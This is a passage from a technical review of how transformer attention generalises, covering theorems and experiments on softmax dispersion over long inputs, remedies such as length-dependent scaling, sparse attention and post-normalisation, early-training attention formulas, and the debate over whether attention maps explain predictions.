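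*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports the same remedy for several small transformers. It calls matching a name across its two roles, as something to predict and as context, trivial for well-trained language models. Ordinary text may supply the bridge, since the same names occur in both roles.

### False associations also carry over

Success in these tests means only that the model extended the pattern. Its conclusion may still be false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, show that this happens easily. They fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The training data included one fact about each person, such as the city where the person lives, and for 20% of them it also included a second fact that always went with the first.

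In one version the second fact was reasonable, such as speaking French for people who live in Paris, and in the others it was arbitrary, such as a programming language tied to a country. For each remaining person, the researchers ranked the ten possible answers by the model's probabilities, with 0 as the top rank. The correct answer's average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for the reasonable pairs, and mostly between 0.15 and 2.1 for the arbitrary ones.

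A random order of all ten answers would give an average rank of 4.5. But a model that knew only which five answers were of the right type would average 2, so the ranks near 2 are weak evidence. The ranks well below 1 show that the models applied the arbitrary link to new people.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model in which gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions. Such a solution stores one link between the two facts and reuses it for everyone, whether or not the link makes sense. This happens only if the value and output matrices train separately. A model that merges them into one matrix fits the training data but does not extend the link. Theorists often merge matrices to simplify a proof, and doing so can change whether a relation carries over.

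### Attention on features outside the training set

In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that predicts how a trained model distributes its attention on new features. They use the in-context task of Huang, Cheng and Liang, in which the model finds the earlier example with the same city and copies its number. They train on one set of perpendicular feature vectors and test on another, with all features equally common.

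Let G be the score gap between matching and non-matching features at the end of training. The simplest case is one in which each new feature has a dot product γ with one training feature and 0 with all the others. The theorem then gives a score gap of γ²G. The overlap counts twice because it weakens both the query and the key. For 101 features and a model that gives the right one 99% of the attention in training, the formula gives these values:

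| Overlap γ | Score gap | Attention ratio R | Share of the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 1,724 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 91 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Attention is quite robust to small changes in the features but deteriorates quickly as the changes grow. At γ = 0, attention is uniform and the model does no better than guessing.

Even new features that are mixtures of the training features can cause failure. In general, the score between two new features u and u′ is

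G × [Pu · Pu′ − (u · m)(u′ · m)]

where Pu is the part of u that lies in the space of the training features, and m is the average direction of those features. Training teaches the model to tell features apart, so it ignores the direction they have in common. If a new feature points exactly along m, all its scores are zero and its attention is uniform.

Under the formula, attention can even favour the wrong feature. For example, two new features in the space of two training features can have components of 0.8 and −0.6 along m. When the first is the query, its score with itself is G × (1 − 0.64) = 0.36G, but its score with the other feature is G × 0.48 = 0.48G. A model that gave the right feature 99% of the attention in training gives it only 37% here, less than the 50% it would get from uniform attention. More training increases G, which worsens this reversal but helps in all the cases in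 the table with γ above 0.

Deng and colleagues compared the theory with BERT, which they trained on fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On three other kinds of text, the error rose as the texts became less similar to the fiction, while on travel writing it stayed roughly level. On a more distant dataset, it fell, rose and fell again. The theory allows both steady and uneven changes, depending on the direction of the shift. Nobody measured that direction in the real texts, so the results agree only loosely with the theory.

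### When fine-tuning damages the original skill

Fine-tuning on the new features can restore performance on them, but it also changes the scores of the original features. Whether this change helps depends on the signs of the overlaps γₖ between each training feature k and its new counterpart. Fine-tuning raises the score of feature k with itself in proportion to γₖ². Its score with another feature n generally falls if γₖ and γₙ have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs.

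Deng and colleagues prove that the loss on feature k falls throughout fine-tuning if γₖ² is greater than −γₖγₙ for every other feature n. If γₖ² is smaller than −γₖγₙ for every n, the loss rises throughout, which is known as forgetting. For example, if γₖ is 0.6 and every other γₙ is −0.2, then γₖ² is 0.36 and −γₖγₙ is 0.12, so the loss falls. If γₖ is 0.2 and every other γₙ is −0.6, then γₖ² is 0.04 and −γₖγₙ is 0.12, so the loss rises. If γₖ² is greater than −γₖγₙ for some features and smaller for others, the theorem does not determine whether the loss rises or falls.

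The experiments only partly match the theorem. When Deng and colleagues rotated BERT's internal vectors and fine-tuned its last layer, forgetting was strongest for rotations near 180° and weakest near 90°. But a standard one-layer transformer also showed forgetting at an overlap of 0.75, where the simplified model improved. They suggest choosing or weighting fine-tuning data by its similarity to the original data, which seems reasonable but doesn't depend on the theorem's details.

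### Comparing the conditions

| Condition | What changes at test time | What the training data need | Where the model stores what carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Layout of the sequence | Many distances, none of them dominant | Attention scores |
| Shared structure | Feature in the image | The same groups of patches | Attention scores |
| Coverage | Wording of the question | Fine-tuning facts that together cover the phrases | Feed-forward layer |
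| Order | The thing in question | Similarities before attributes, or both together | Value matrix |

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, a model trained on many layouts can still fail on a new question format.

Diversity and coverage both require varied data, but in both theorems variety helps only when many different examples strengthen the same parameters. More distances do this in the copying task, as do more phrases per fact in the task with stored facts. Adding triggers to the first task or enlarging the pool of phrases in the second hurts, because it adds parameters to train and leaves fewer examples for each.

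Shared structure and order are closely related because in both cases the model first learns which things belong together, then learns something new about them while the earlier knowledge stays fixed. The benefit depends on whether the first stage grouped the right things, and in the theorems the second stage can't correct a wrong grouping.

The conditions also differ in what an attention map can reveal. In the copying task, the two rules attend to different tokens whenever the layout changes, so the map shows which rule the model uses. In the model of Xu and Chen, attention already separates the subject and the phrase from the context before fine-tuning, so the same attention pattern can come before a run that makes nearly every stored fact accessible or one that leaves many inaccessible.

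## Does the separation hold on longer inputs?

Models often have to process inputs longer than any in their training data. The extra length can reduce the attention on related tokens even when the model scores every token as well as before. Suppose an input has one related token, and training has given it an attention ratio R of 891. The share formula gives that token 90% of the attention among 100 tokens, but only about 8% among 10,000.

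| Tokens in the input | Share at R = 891 | R needed for a 90% share | Score gap needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 891 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 47% | 8,991 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 89,991 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 899,991 | 13.7 |

At 10,000 tokens, the score gap must be about 4.6 larger to restore the 90% share, and each further tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3. This spreading of attention over more tokens is called dispersion. The figures assume that the added tokens score as low as the old unrelated ones, and dispersion is worse if some resemble the related token. If the number of related tokens grows in proportion to the input, their total share doesn't fall.

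### Why softmax disperses

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax attention must disperse under two conditions. The scores must stay within fixed limits however long the input is, and the temperature must be fixed and above zero. The temperature θ is a number that divides the scores before softmax, so a lower temperature makes attention more selective. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, every attention weight w in an input of n tokens satisfies

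(1/n) exp(−δ/θ) ≤ w ≤ (1/n) exp(δ/θ)

Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so no single token can keep a fixed share.

A second theorem shows that the scores stay within fixed limits in a common type of transformer, one with a finite vocabulary, continuous feed-forward layers and softmax attention over the whole input. An attention layer averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the range of those vectors, and a continuous feed-forward layer turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs. Queries and keys therefore remain bounded at any input length, and so do their dot products.

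The theorem doesn't cover some designs, such as ALiBi, a positional scheme. ALiBi subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with the distance between the tokens, so the scores have no lower limit. This can keep attention on nearby tokens at any input length, but it doesn't help the model attend to a related token that is far away.

The theorem is also compatible with the results in which the score gap grows without bound during training, because any real run stops at a finite gap. In the model of Tarzanagh and colleagues, R grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so keeping the same share on inputs ten times as long would take about ten times as many steps.

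How soon dispersion matters depends on δ, the spread of a head's attention scores. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in each attention head of Gemma 2B, a small language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, with an average of 5.7. Even if all other tokens had the lowest score, a head with the average spread could give its top token at most about 7% of the attention. A head with the largest spread could give it 99.8%, and that share could stay above half for inputs of up to about 2.6 million tokens.

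### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with one attention head on sets of up to 16 items. Each item had a random value and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to predict the class of the item with the largest value. As the sets grew, the attention weights spread out and accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing would give 10%.

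Dispersion is probably not the only cause. When values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the two largest differ by 0.06 on average in a set of 16 but by only 0.00006 in a set of 16,384. A network trained on small sets may not be able to tell such close values apart, and on large sets the wrong item sometimes got the highest score. Making attention more selective then makes the error worse, which is why setting the temperature to zero after training lowers accuracy.

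The researchers instead reduced the temperature by an amount that depended on how spread out the attention was. Without retraining, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. It requires two softmax calculations instead of one. The adjustment didn't work when they applied it directly to Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks, partly because a single number in those tasks can span several tokens. It improved results on nearly all the tasks when they fine-tuned the model with it. They call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

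### A guarantee up to a chosen length

Gradient descent can still produce attention that works on longer inputs, as long as their length is bounded. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that specify which of their tokens are related. Each input consists of T random tokens and a query that lists q of their positions, and the model has to output the average of the tokens at those positions. Gradient descent on the population loss trains a one-layer transformer's value matrix and combined query-key matrix together, starting from zero.

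If each position has its own fixed vector, orthogonal to the others, the loss falls below any chosen ε within on the order of T²/ε steps, where T is the input length. This ignores logarithmic factors and the dependence on step size and token dimension. Doubling the input length therefore quadruples the bound on training time.

To handle longer inputs, Wang and colleagues use random positional encodings. Each position receives a new random vector at every training step, and the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The query vector has a dot product of 1 with the vector of each listed position and close to 0 with the rest. Because the vectors keep changing, the network cannot adapt to particular ones and instead learns to compare the query with whatever vectors are present. The same comparison works for positions that never occurred in training.

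They prove that if the loss at training length T₁ is ε, the loss at a longer length T₂ is at most a constant times

(T₂/T₁)² × ε

The square comes from dispersion, meaning that attention spreads to more unlisted tokens as the input gets longer. Suppose the model gives three listed tokens among 200 a combined 99% of the attention. With the same score gap, they receive 98% among 400 tokens. The attention on the other tokens doubles, and the squared error it causes roughly quadruples.

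In the dispersion theorem, Veličković and colleagues take a trained model and let the input grow without limit. Wang and colleagues instead choose a maximum length first, then train until the score gap is large enough for it. The random vectors must also be long enough for that maximum, although their required length grows only with its logarithm.

In experiments with three listed tokens among 200, a model with random encodings reached near-zero loss on inputs of 250 to 400 tokens. With fixed encodings, the loss on those inputs plateaued above zero, probably because the attention matrix had adapted to the 200 vectors used in training.

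Wang and colleagues also compare transformers with fully connected networks, in which each first-layer neuron receives the whole input. For T tokens with d entries each, such a network needs at least Td first-layer neurons to reach arbitrarily low error. With fewer, the input can change in some direction that alters the right answer but not the network's output. The experiments used 200 tokens with 5 entries each, so a fully connected network would need at least 1,000 first-layer neurons, compared with a transformer width of 175.

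However, the proven minimum error for a smaller network is tiny, about a thousandth of the error from always answering zero in this example. The theorem therefore rules out that a narrow fully connected network can solve the task almost perfectly, but not that it can solve it fairly well.

### Chains of written steps

A language model can solve a long problem by writing down each intermediate result, which is called chain-of-thought. At each step, attention has to find the information needed for the next step. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove how far a one-layer transformer can extend such a chain beyond its training length.

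Consider a dial with positions 0 to 5 and this input:

- b = turn a by 2
- c = turn b by 5
- d = turn c by 1
- a = 3.

The model has to write "b = 5", then "c = 4", then "d = 5". Each of these statements enters the attention layer as a single vector. To write "c = 4", the model must attend to "c = turn b by 5" for the action and to "b = 5" for the current state. All other statements are unrelated at that step.

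The theorems cover two families of actions. In the simply transitive family, exactly one action leads from any state to any other. On the dial, for example, only a turn by 2 leads from 3 to 5. In the symmetry family, every rearrangement of the states is an action, so several actions can lead from one state to another. With five states, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move the first state to the third place. If a widely held conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve chains of these rearrangements at every length without writing intermediate steps.

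Training for both families begins with one-step chains. These contain only the two statements the model needs, so uniform attention is enough, and the feed-forward layer learns to apply the actions. That layer then stays fixed while attention learns from two-step chains, where one of the actions is irrelevant at each step.

For simply transitive actions, the share of attention on unneeded statements falls to order d⁻ᶜ, where d is now the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The model then solves chains of up to order dᶜ steps, although it trained on chains of at most two steps. For symmetry actions, the theorem guarantees only that this share is below a constant smaller than 1%, which is enough for the model to solve chains twice as long as those in training.

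Under the share formula, this difference has a large effect on longer inputs. If 1% of the attention is misdirected at the training length, about 2% is misdirected at twice that length, 9% at ten times and 50% at a hundred times. If the misdirected share is 0.01% at the training length, it is still only about 1% at a hundred times that length.

#### Why the actions make a difference

Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker concentration to distractors, which are unneeded statements whose action would also produce the right next state. Attending to a distractor does not hurt the prediction, so training can reach a low loss while attention still goes to the wrong statement.

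Distractors probably don't explain the whole difference, because a random rearrangement of five states is only slightly more likely to produce the right next state than a random turn of a six-position dial. The probabilities are 1/5 (24/120) and 1/6. The proof also depends on the feed-forward layer, which responds equally strongly to the correct action and the current state in the simply transitive case, but unequally in the symmetry case. The unequal response makes it harder for training to balance attention between the two statements the model needs.

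The theorem also doesn't prove that the model fails on much longer symmetry chains; the evidence for that comes from experiments with the six-position dial and the rearrangements of five states. After training on chains of 5 steps, the model was almost perfect on dial chains of up to 160 steps, but its accuracy on rearrangements dropped at much shorter lengths. The test was demanding because the model had to continue from its own earlier answers. A model that gets 99.9% of individual steps right would complete a 160-step chain without error only about 85% of the time.

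#### Training on its own answers

A model that can solve chains twice as long as its training examples can correctly label those longer chains for another round of training. Huang and colleagues prove that repeating this works for symmetry actions. In each round, the model trains on chains twice as long as before, using its own most likely answers as labels. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, it solves the longest chains the task allows.

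The longer examples contain more unneeded statements, so misdirected attention raises the loss more, and training on them widens the score gap. When the length doubles, the gap has to grow by only ln 2, or about 0.69, to keep the same share of attention. In the experiment, three rounds increased the training length from 5 to 10, 20 and then 40, and the resulting model was almost perfect on rearrangement chains of up to 160 steps.

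These guarantees have limits consistent with dispersion. In the simply transitive case, the final score gap is proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the vocabulary size limits how long the input can be. The model has no information about positions, and training can change only the parts of the attention matrix that compare variable names. This helps with length because the model finds each statement by its variable. When the researchers shuffled the statements that define the actions, attention followed them to their new positions.

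### Making scores grow with length

One remedy for dispersion is to let the temperature vary with input length. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a learned number. If one token's score exceeds every other score by g before this scaling, the ratio of its attention to any other token's is n^(sg), which grows with the input length.

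| Lead before scaling | Attention ratio R | Share among 100 tokens | Share among 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/s | √n | 9% | 1% |
| 1/s | n | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5/s | n^1.5 | 91% | 99% |

A lead above 1/s therefore produces sharper attention on longer inputs, while a smaller lead still disperses.

Nakanishi trained a language model with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The method added one parameter per attention head, 144 in total, and reduced the training loss by about 0.008. After an adjustment to the positional encoding, with no further training, the model kept a low loss on inputs up to about ten times the training length, while an ordinary model's loss rose noticeably. Models that switched to the new scaling after training gained less and did worse on short inputs, but switching for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps gave most of the benefit. A version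 that added a learned constant to the multiplier had the lowest training loss but did worse on long inputs, so training loss is a poor guide to performance there.

Dispersion is a separate problem from unfamiliar positions. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that the same scaling improved retrieval of a hidden key from long texts with almost every positional encoding tested, and that a good encoding was not enough by itself.

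Too much scaling also does harm. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified layer in which every token has a similarity of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. The layer multiplies the scores by γ ln n. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), attention becomes uniform on long inputs, and without a direct connection past the layer, all tokens end up pointing in the same direction. Above that value, each token attends only to itself, so no information moves between tokens. The value 1/(1 − ρ) is the threshold in the table, because each token's similarity with itself exceeds its similarity with any other token by 1 − ρ.

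The right amount of scaling depends on how the scores are distributed. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) count the tokens, including the top one, that score within a distance t of the top score. The critical size of the multiplier is the logarithm of that count divided by t, maximized over all t. A multiplier far below this size leaves the leading tokens unseparated, and a multiplier far above it gives a single token all the attention.

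Suppose 10,000 tokens score within 2 of the top, and 10 of them score within 0.1. The whole group gives a multiplier of (ln 10,000)/2 = 4.6, but the ten closest competitors give (ln 10)/0.1 = 23. A few near-ties can require far more scaling than thousands of tokens that trail by more. If all competitors trail by the same fixed gap, the critical multiplier grows as ln n. If the scores are independent Gaussian numbers, it grows only as √(ln n), because the top score rises as the input gets longer.

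The best rule also varies between real models. Hayase and Karakida varied the exponent of ln n in Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model whose default exponent is 1. On texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, the model predicted words best with exponents of about 2 to 2.5. When they trained a small GPT model with a separate multiplier for each length, exponents of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted the learned values. The two experiments measure different things, but neither supports ln n as a universal rule.

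### Giving unrelated tokens zero weight

Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so each new token takes some attention from the others. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace it with α-entmax, in which the weight of token j is

wⱼ = [(α − 1)sⱼ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

Here sⱼ is the token's score, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. A token gets exactly zero weight if (α − 1)sⱼ is at or below τ, and adding any number of such tokens leaves the other weights unchanged. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax.

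At α = 1.5, the value used in the experiments, a token whose score is at least 2 higher than every other token's receives all the attention, regardless of input length. With softmax, the gap needed to concentrate attention on one token keeps growing as the input gets longer.

Vasylenko and colleagues prove that α-entmax avoids complete dispersion if the number of tokens above the threshold grows more slowly than the input length n, as n^β with β below 1. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce scores that meet this condition. A token with zero weight also receives no gradient through its score, so if the model wrongly gives a related token zero weight on some input, training on that input cannot directly raise the token's score.

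A fixed threshold can also exclude too many tokens as inputs grow, because the range of scores tends to widen. The researchers therefore developed ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by δ + β(ln n)^γ before applying α-entmax. δ is a constant (1 in the experiments), and the model calculates β and γ for each query and attention head. A negative γ weakens the scaling on longer inputs. The table shows exact-match accuracy on two synthetic tasks for models trained on 64-token inputs. It also shows how well language models with 420 million parameters, trained on 2,048-token inputs, retrieved a hidden passage. "Scaled softmax" is Nakanishi's method.

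| Attention function | Recall of stored pairs, 16,384 tokens | Recall of stored pairs, 65,536 tokens | Reversing a sequence, 256 tokens | Hidden passage, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Scaled softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 28.5% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.4% |

Zero weights alone gave mixed results, and plain α-entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 16,384 tokens. Combining zero weights with flexible scaling produced the large improvement. All the models used ALiBi in half their attention heads and no positional encoding in the rest, which may explain why even softmax did well far beyond its training length.

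On a harder retrieval task, ASEntmax's accuracy fell to 25.4% at 8,192 tokens, four times the training length. No method could sort sequences eight times the training length. For copying, Vasylenko and colleagues report that plain α-entmax fell to 0.2% at 16 times the training length, while softmax stayed at 99.4%. But the published α-entmax figures for copying are the same as those for reversing a sequence, listed at different lengths, so one set may be a transcription error.

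The main practical drawback of alternatives to softmax is software. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, notes that they need specialised implementations and cannot use FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing softmax attention. Vasylenko and colleagues rely on a separate program, AdaSplash. Length-dependent scaling of ordinary softmax only requires multiplying the queries by a number.

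### Rescaling the diluted output

Another approach leaves the attention weights alone and corrects the size of the layer's output. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the model sees s different tokens from a known set and must assign equal probability to each missing token. Uniform attention suits this task because every input token matters. Each one lowers its own output score, but averaging over s tokens divides this effect by s.

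Zsámboki and colleagues study a simple model with uniform attention that meets a balance condition. They prove that if it separates missing from present tokens by more than C at lengths 1 and 2, it separates them by more than 2C/s at length s. If C is 10, the guaranteed separation for 5 tokens is 4, which makes each missing token at least 55 times as likely as a present one. For 50 tokens, the guaranteed separation is 0.4, which makes it only about 1.5 times as likely. The model always ranks missing tokens above present ones, but its predictions become much less certain as the input gets longer.

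Post-normalisation rescales vectors to a standard size after the attention step. This restores the output's original strength if a longer input has only shrunk it, but it can't remove unrelated information that has mixed with the signal. Suppose again that R is 891 and that each unrelated token contributes independent noise as large as the related token's value before weighting. In relative units, the related token then contributes a signal of 891. Among 10,000 tokens, the combined noise is about √9,999, or 100, so the signal is still clear and rescaling helps. Among 1,000,000 tokens, the noise is about 1,000 and exceeds the signal. If the unrelated values share a common direction, they add up faster, and rescaling fails on much shorter inputs.

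Experiments over many random training settings partly support the method. On the missing-token task with a set of nine tokens, all the designs with some form of post-normalisation worked on longer inputs after training on sequences of 3 or more. They also did better at finding the largest item and at predicting correctly nested brackets. The designs were also trained on two simple languages of zeros and ones, with lengths up to 100. Normalising both the inputs and outputs of each layer helped with one language up to length 460, but all the designs did about equally well on the other.

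The original transformer normalised the sum of a layer's input and output. Normalising the output before adding it to the input corrects the dilution more directly, because the input does not shrink with length. This may be why the designs that did so had some of the best results. The original arrangement can also make training unstable at the start, so many later transformers normalise only the inputs to each layer.

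## Can attention in a real language model show that a feature will generalise?

An attention map from a real language model shows weights that many layers and heads learned together from ordinary text. Nearly all the theorems concern much simpler settings, so it matters which simplifications researchers have managed to remove.

### How far the theorems reach

Each common simplification removes a specific difficulty. With one layer, attention acts directly on the input, not on the output of earlier attention. Merging the key and query matrices makes each score a linear function of the parameters. With orthogonal tokens, raising one pair's score doesn't change the scores of other pairs. Staged training keeps the value vectors fixed while the scores change, and with planted data, the theorist knows which pairs are related.

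Three papers from 2026 come closer to real models. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues) analyses several layers trained together on ordinary text. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues) covers two layers with rotary position encoding, which many current language models use. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (Liu and Herty) studies networks of any depth.

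| Simplification | Work that relaxes it | What that work still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Im and colleagues | Early training, no feed-forward layers |
| One layer | Cheng and colleagues | Two layers, trained one after the other |
| One layer | Liu and Herty | Infinitely many heads |
| Merged key and query matrices | Jiang and colleagues, on benign overfitting | One layer, planted data |
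| Orthogonal tokens | *Focus and Dilution*, where the embeddings also train | One layer, one head, planted data |
| Staged training | The paper on word co-occurrence | A task that uniform attention can solve |
| Planted data | Im and colleagues | Merged matrices, orthogonal tokens |

None of these works removes all the simplifications at once. Without planted data, there is no list of the related pairs, so a theorem about ordinary text can describe what attention learns but cannot show whether attention has learned the right relation.

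### Early weights from word statistics

Im and colleagues start with all the matrices close to zero. At that point, one term in each gradient is much larger than the rest, and it depends only on how words are distributed in the training text. Keeping only that term gives a formula for every matrix after a few steps. The formulas combine three statistics:

- The next-word statistic, B, is high when one word often directly follows another. In a collection of children's stories, it links "red" with "ball" and "truck".
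- The interchangeability statistic, BᵀB, is high for words that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
- The context statistic, Φ, is high when one word often occurs somewhere before another. It links "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

After s steps of size η, the output matrix is approximately sη × B, and the value matrix is approximately ½s(s − 1)η² × ΦᵀBᵀ. The attention matrix is approximately a number of order s⁴η⁴ times a matrix Q that combines all three statistics. The output matrix therefore grows first, then the value matrix, then the attention matrix. The simpler models usually follow the same order, but here it arises in a single run in which everything trains together.

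In the running example, the model has read "The dogs by the gate" and the next word is "bark". The query comes from "gate", the last word read. "Dogs" gets credit if it often occurs before "bark" or before words interchangeable with "bark". This sentence's contribution to Q's entry for "gate" and "dogs" is the credit for "dogs" minus the average credit of the words read so far. Q averages such contributions over the whole text.

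This agrees with the gradient formula, in which a token's attention score rises when the token is more useful than average. The same combination of statistics determines both the credit "dogs" receives and, through the value and output matrices, how strongly attending to "dogs" supports "bark".

But the entry depends only on the two words, not on their roles in the sentence. In "The cat near the dogs by the gate", it raises the score for "dogs" by the same amount when "gate" is the query, even though the subject is now "cat". A term for relative position could shift the scores, but it doesn't depend on grammar either. The attention that forms first therefore reflects which words occur together in the text. A model that attends to subjects as such must learn to do so after this stage.

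### From five steps to a practical model

The experiments are stronger evidence than the guarantee, which covers very little training. The number of steps times the step size, sη, must be at most the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L), where T is the length of the input and L is the number of layers. For three layers and inputs of 200 words, the limit is 0.028, which allows five steps of size 0.005. For attention, the printed error bound after those five steps is more than 1,000 times the number that multiplies Q, so the bound is informative only if Q is very large.

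Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using only the 3,000 most frequent words and a step size of 0.005. They compared the learned matrices with the formulas over 100 passes through the data. The cosine similarity never fell below 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix.

With steps ten times as large, all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. So even this longer run covers only an early part of training.

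Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size. After five steps of size 0.005, the number that multiplies Q is about 0.00000002. Unless Q is very large, all scores are then nearly equal, so every attention ratio is close to 1. The formula predicts which tokens attention will start to favour, but a similarity of 0.9995 doesn't show that it favours them strongly.

The researchers also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. It has feed-forward layers and many heads, so its weights can't be read directly as links between words. They passed each token through the model individually, converted each layer's average query-key matrix into a table of token pairs, and did a similar analysis of the formula's Q. Then they compared the covariance matrices of the two tables. This tests whether the same tokens have similar attention profiles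 in both, which is a weaker test than checking whether each token attends to the tokens the formula predicts.

Early in training, the agreement was strong in every layer except the first. As training continued, the model drifted from the formulas, starting in the earlier layers, and individual heads specialised fastest in the middle layers. The theory seems to describe the early training of a practical model fairly well, but the attention maps people usually want to interpret come from the end of training, after this drift.

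### Attention that depends only on distance

In some heads of a trained model, a high attention weight hardly depends on which two tokens it connects. Cheng and colleagues study heads in which each token attends to the one a fixed number of places back. Such a head appears as a diagonal line on an attention map.

A search for diagonal attention heads covered three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), using 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. A head counted as diagonal if the token at a fixed distance received at least 10% of the attention on average. Under uniform attention, the previous token would receive about 0.15% on average. All three models had diagonal heads at distances below five.

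The researchers then replaced the prompts with strings of random tokens. The diagonals remained, generally about as strong as on real text or stronger. No two tokens in a random string are related by content, so the high attention ratios in these heads can't reflect a relation between words.

Rotary position encoding explains how this happens. It rotates pieces of each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, each piece at its own speed. In the diagonal heads, the queries or the keys are nearly identical for all tokens before the rotation, so content hardly affects the scores. The score between positions i and j is then roughly a sum of waves that depends only on the distance between them:

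Σₗ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

The θₗ are the rotation speeds, and the Aₗ and φₗ are almost the same for every pair of tokens. Attention peaks at the distance where the waves line up. Removing some of the fastest rotations from the calculation weakened the diagonals most, and removing slow ones had the least effect.

Cheng and colleagues also report diagonals at distances above 500, but they lowered the threshold to 0.1% for them. That is only about two to six times what uniform attention would give, so these diagonals reflect much weaker preferences.

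A diagonal head can still be useful. In the paper's theorem, a two-layer model reads items, each followed by its number, and must give the number for a final item. The first layer learns to attend from each number to the item just before it. The second layer can then find the number whose item matches the final one. Gradient descent trains both layers to put close to 100% of their attention on the right tokens.

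The proof assumes, based on the real models, that all token vectors share a common direction and that the waves add up to a sharp peak. It also keeps several older simplifications: only the query matrices are trained, one layer at a time, and the items are orthogonal. The trained model handles new rules for turning items into numbers, as long as the items and the layout stay the same.

"Generalise" therefore refers to two different findings in this paper. On random strings, the attention pattern carries over, although there is nothing to predict. In the theorem, the model's answers carry over too, because attending to the previous token is what the task requires.

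### What changes with depth

Liu and Herty ask whether training reaches the lowest possible loss. They assume infinitely many heads, described by a distribution over their parameters. In a single layer, the output is an average over the heads, so mixing two distributions mixes their outputs in the same proportion. If the loss is also convex in the output, the mixture's loss is at most the average of the two losses, weighted in that proportion. This rules out poor solutions in which training could get stuck.

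They prove that, with some noise in the training and under further technical conditions, a single layer converges exponentially fast from any starting point to the solution that minimises the loss plus a penalty that grows with the noise. Reducing the noise brings this solution closer to the minimum of the original loss, which is reached only in the limit of no noise, but it also reduces the guaranteed speed of convergence proportionally.

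Stacking layers destroys the mixing property, because the heads in one layer change the input of the next. For deep models, Liu and Herty prove convergence only if the initial loss is already within a certain distance of the minimum:

λ⁴ / (16K(λ + 2ΛK))

Here λ and Λ measure how strongly the parameters can change the output in its least and most responsive directions, and K is an upper limit on how fast this responsiveness changes during training. If λ is 0.1 and both Λ and K are 1, the initial loss must be within about 0.000003 of the minimum. Liu and Herty call the gap between the two results one of the central open questions. Their theorems assume that every token can attend to every other, but in most language models tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

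Even a proof that deep models always reach the lowest loss would not answer the question about attention. Jelassi and colleagues' image classifier could reach high accuracy without patch association, so we can't infer a model's attention pattern from a low loss.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The theorems do not cover a fully trained language model, so the case for interpreting its attention maps has to rest on measurements. Researchers have argued about how to interpret attention since before transformers dominated the field. The two best-known papers studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word and were often combined with an attention layer.

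Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, including how much the prediction changed when the word's vector changed slightly. The weights often didn't correlate with these measures. The researchers also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They concluded that standard attention layers do not provide meaningful explanations.

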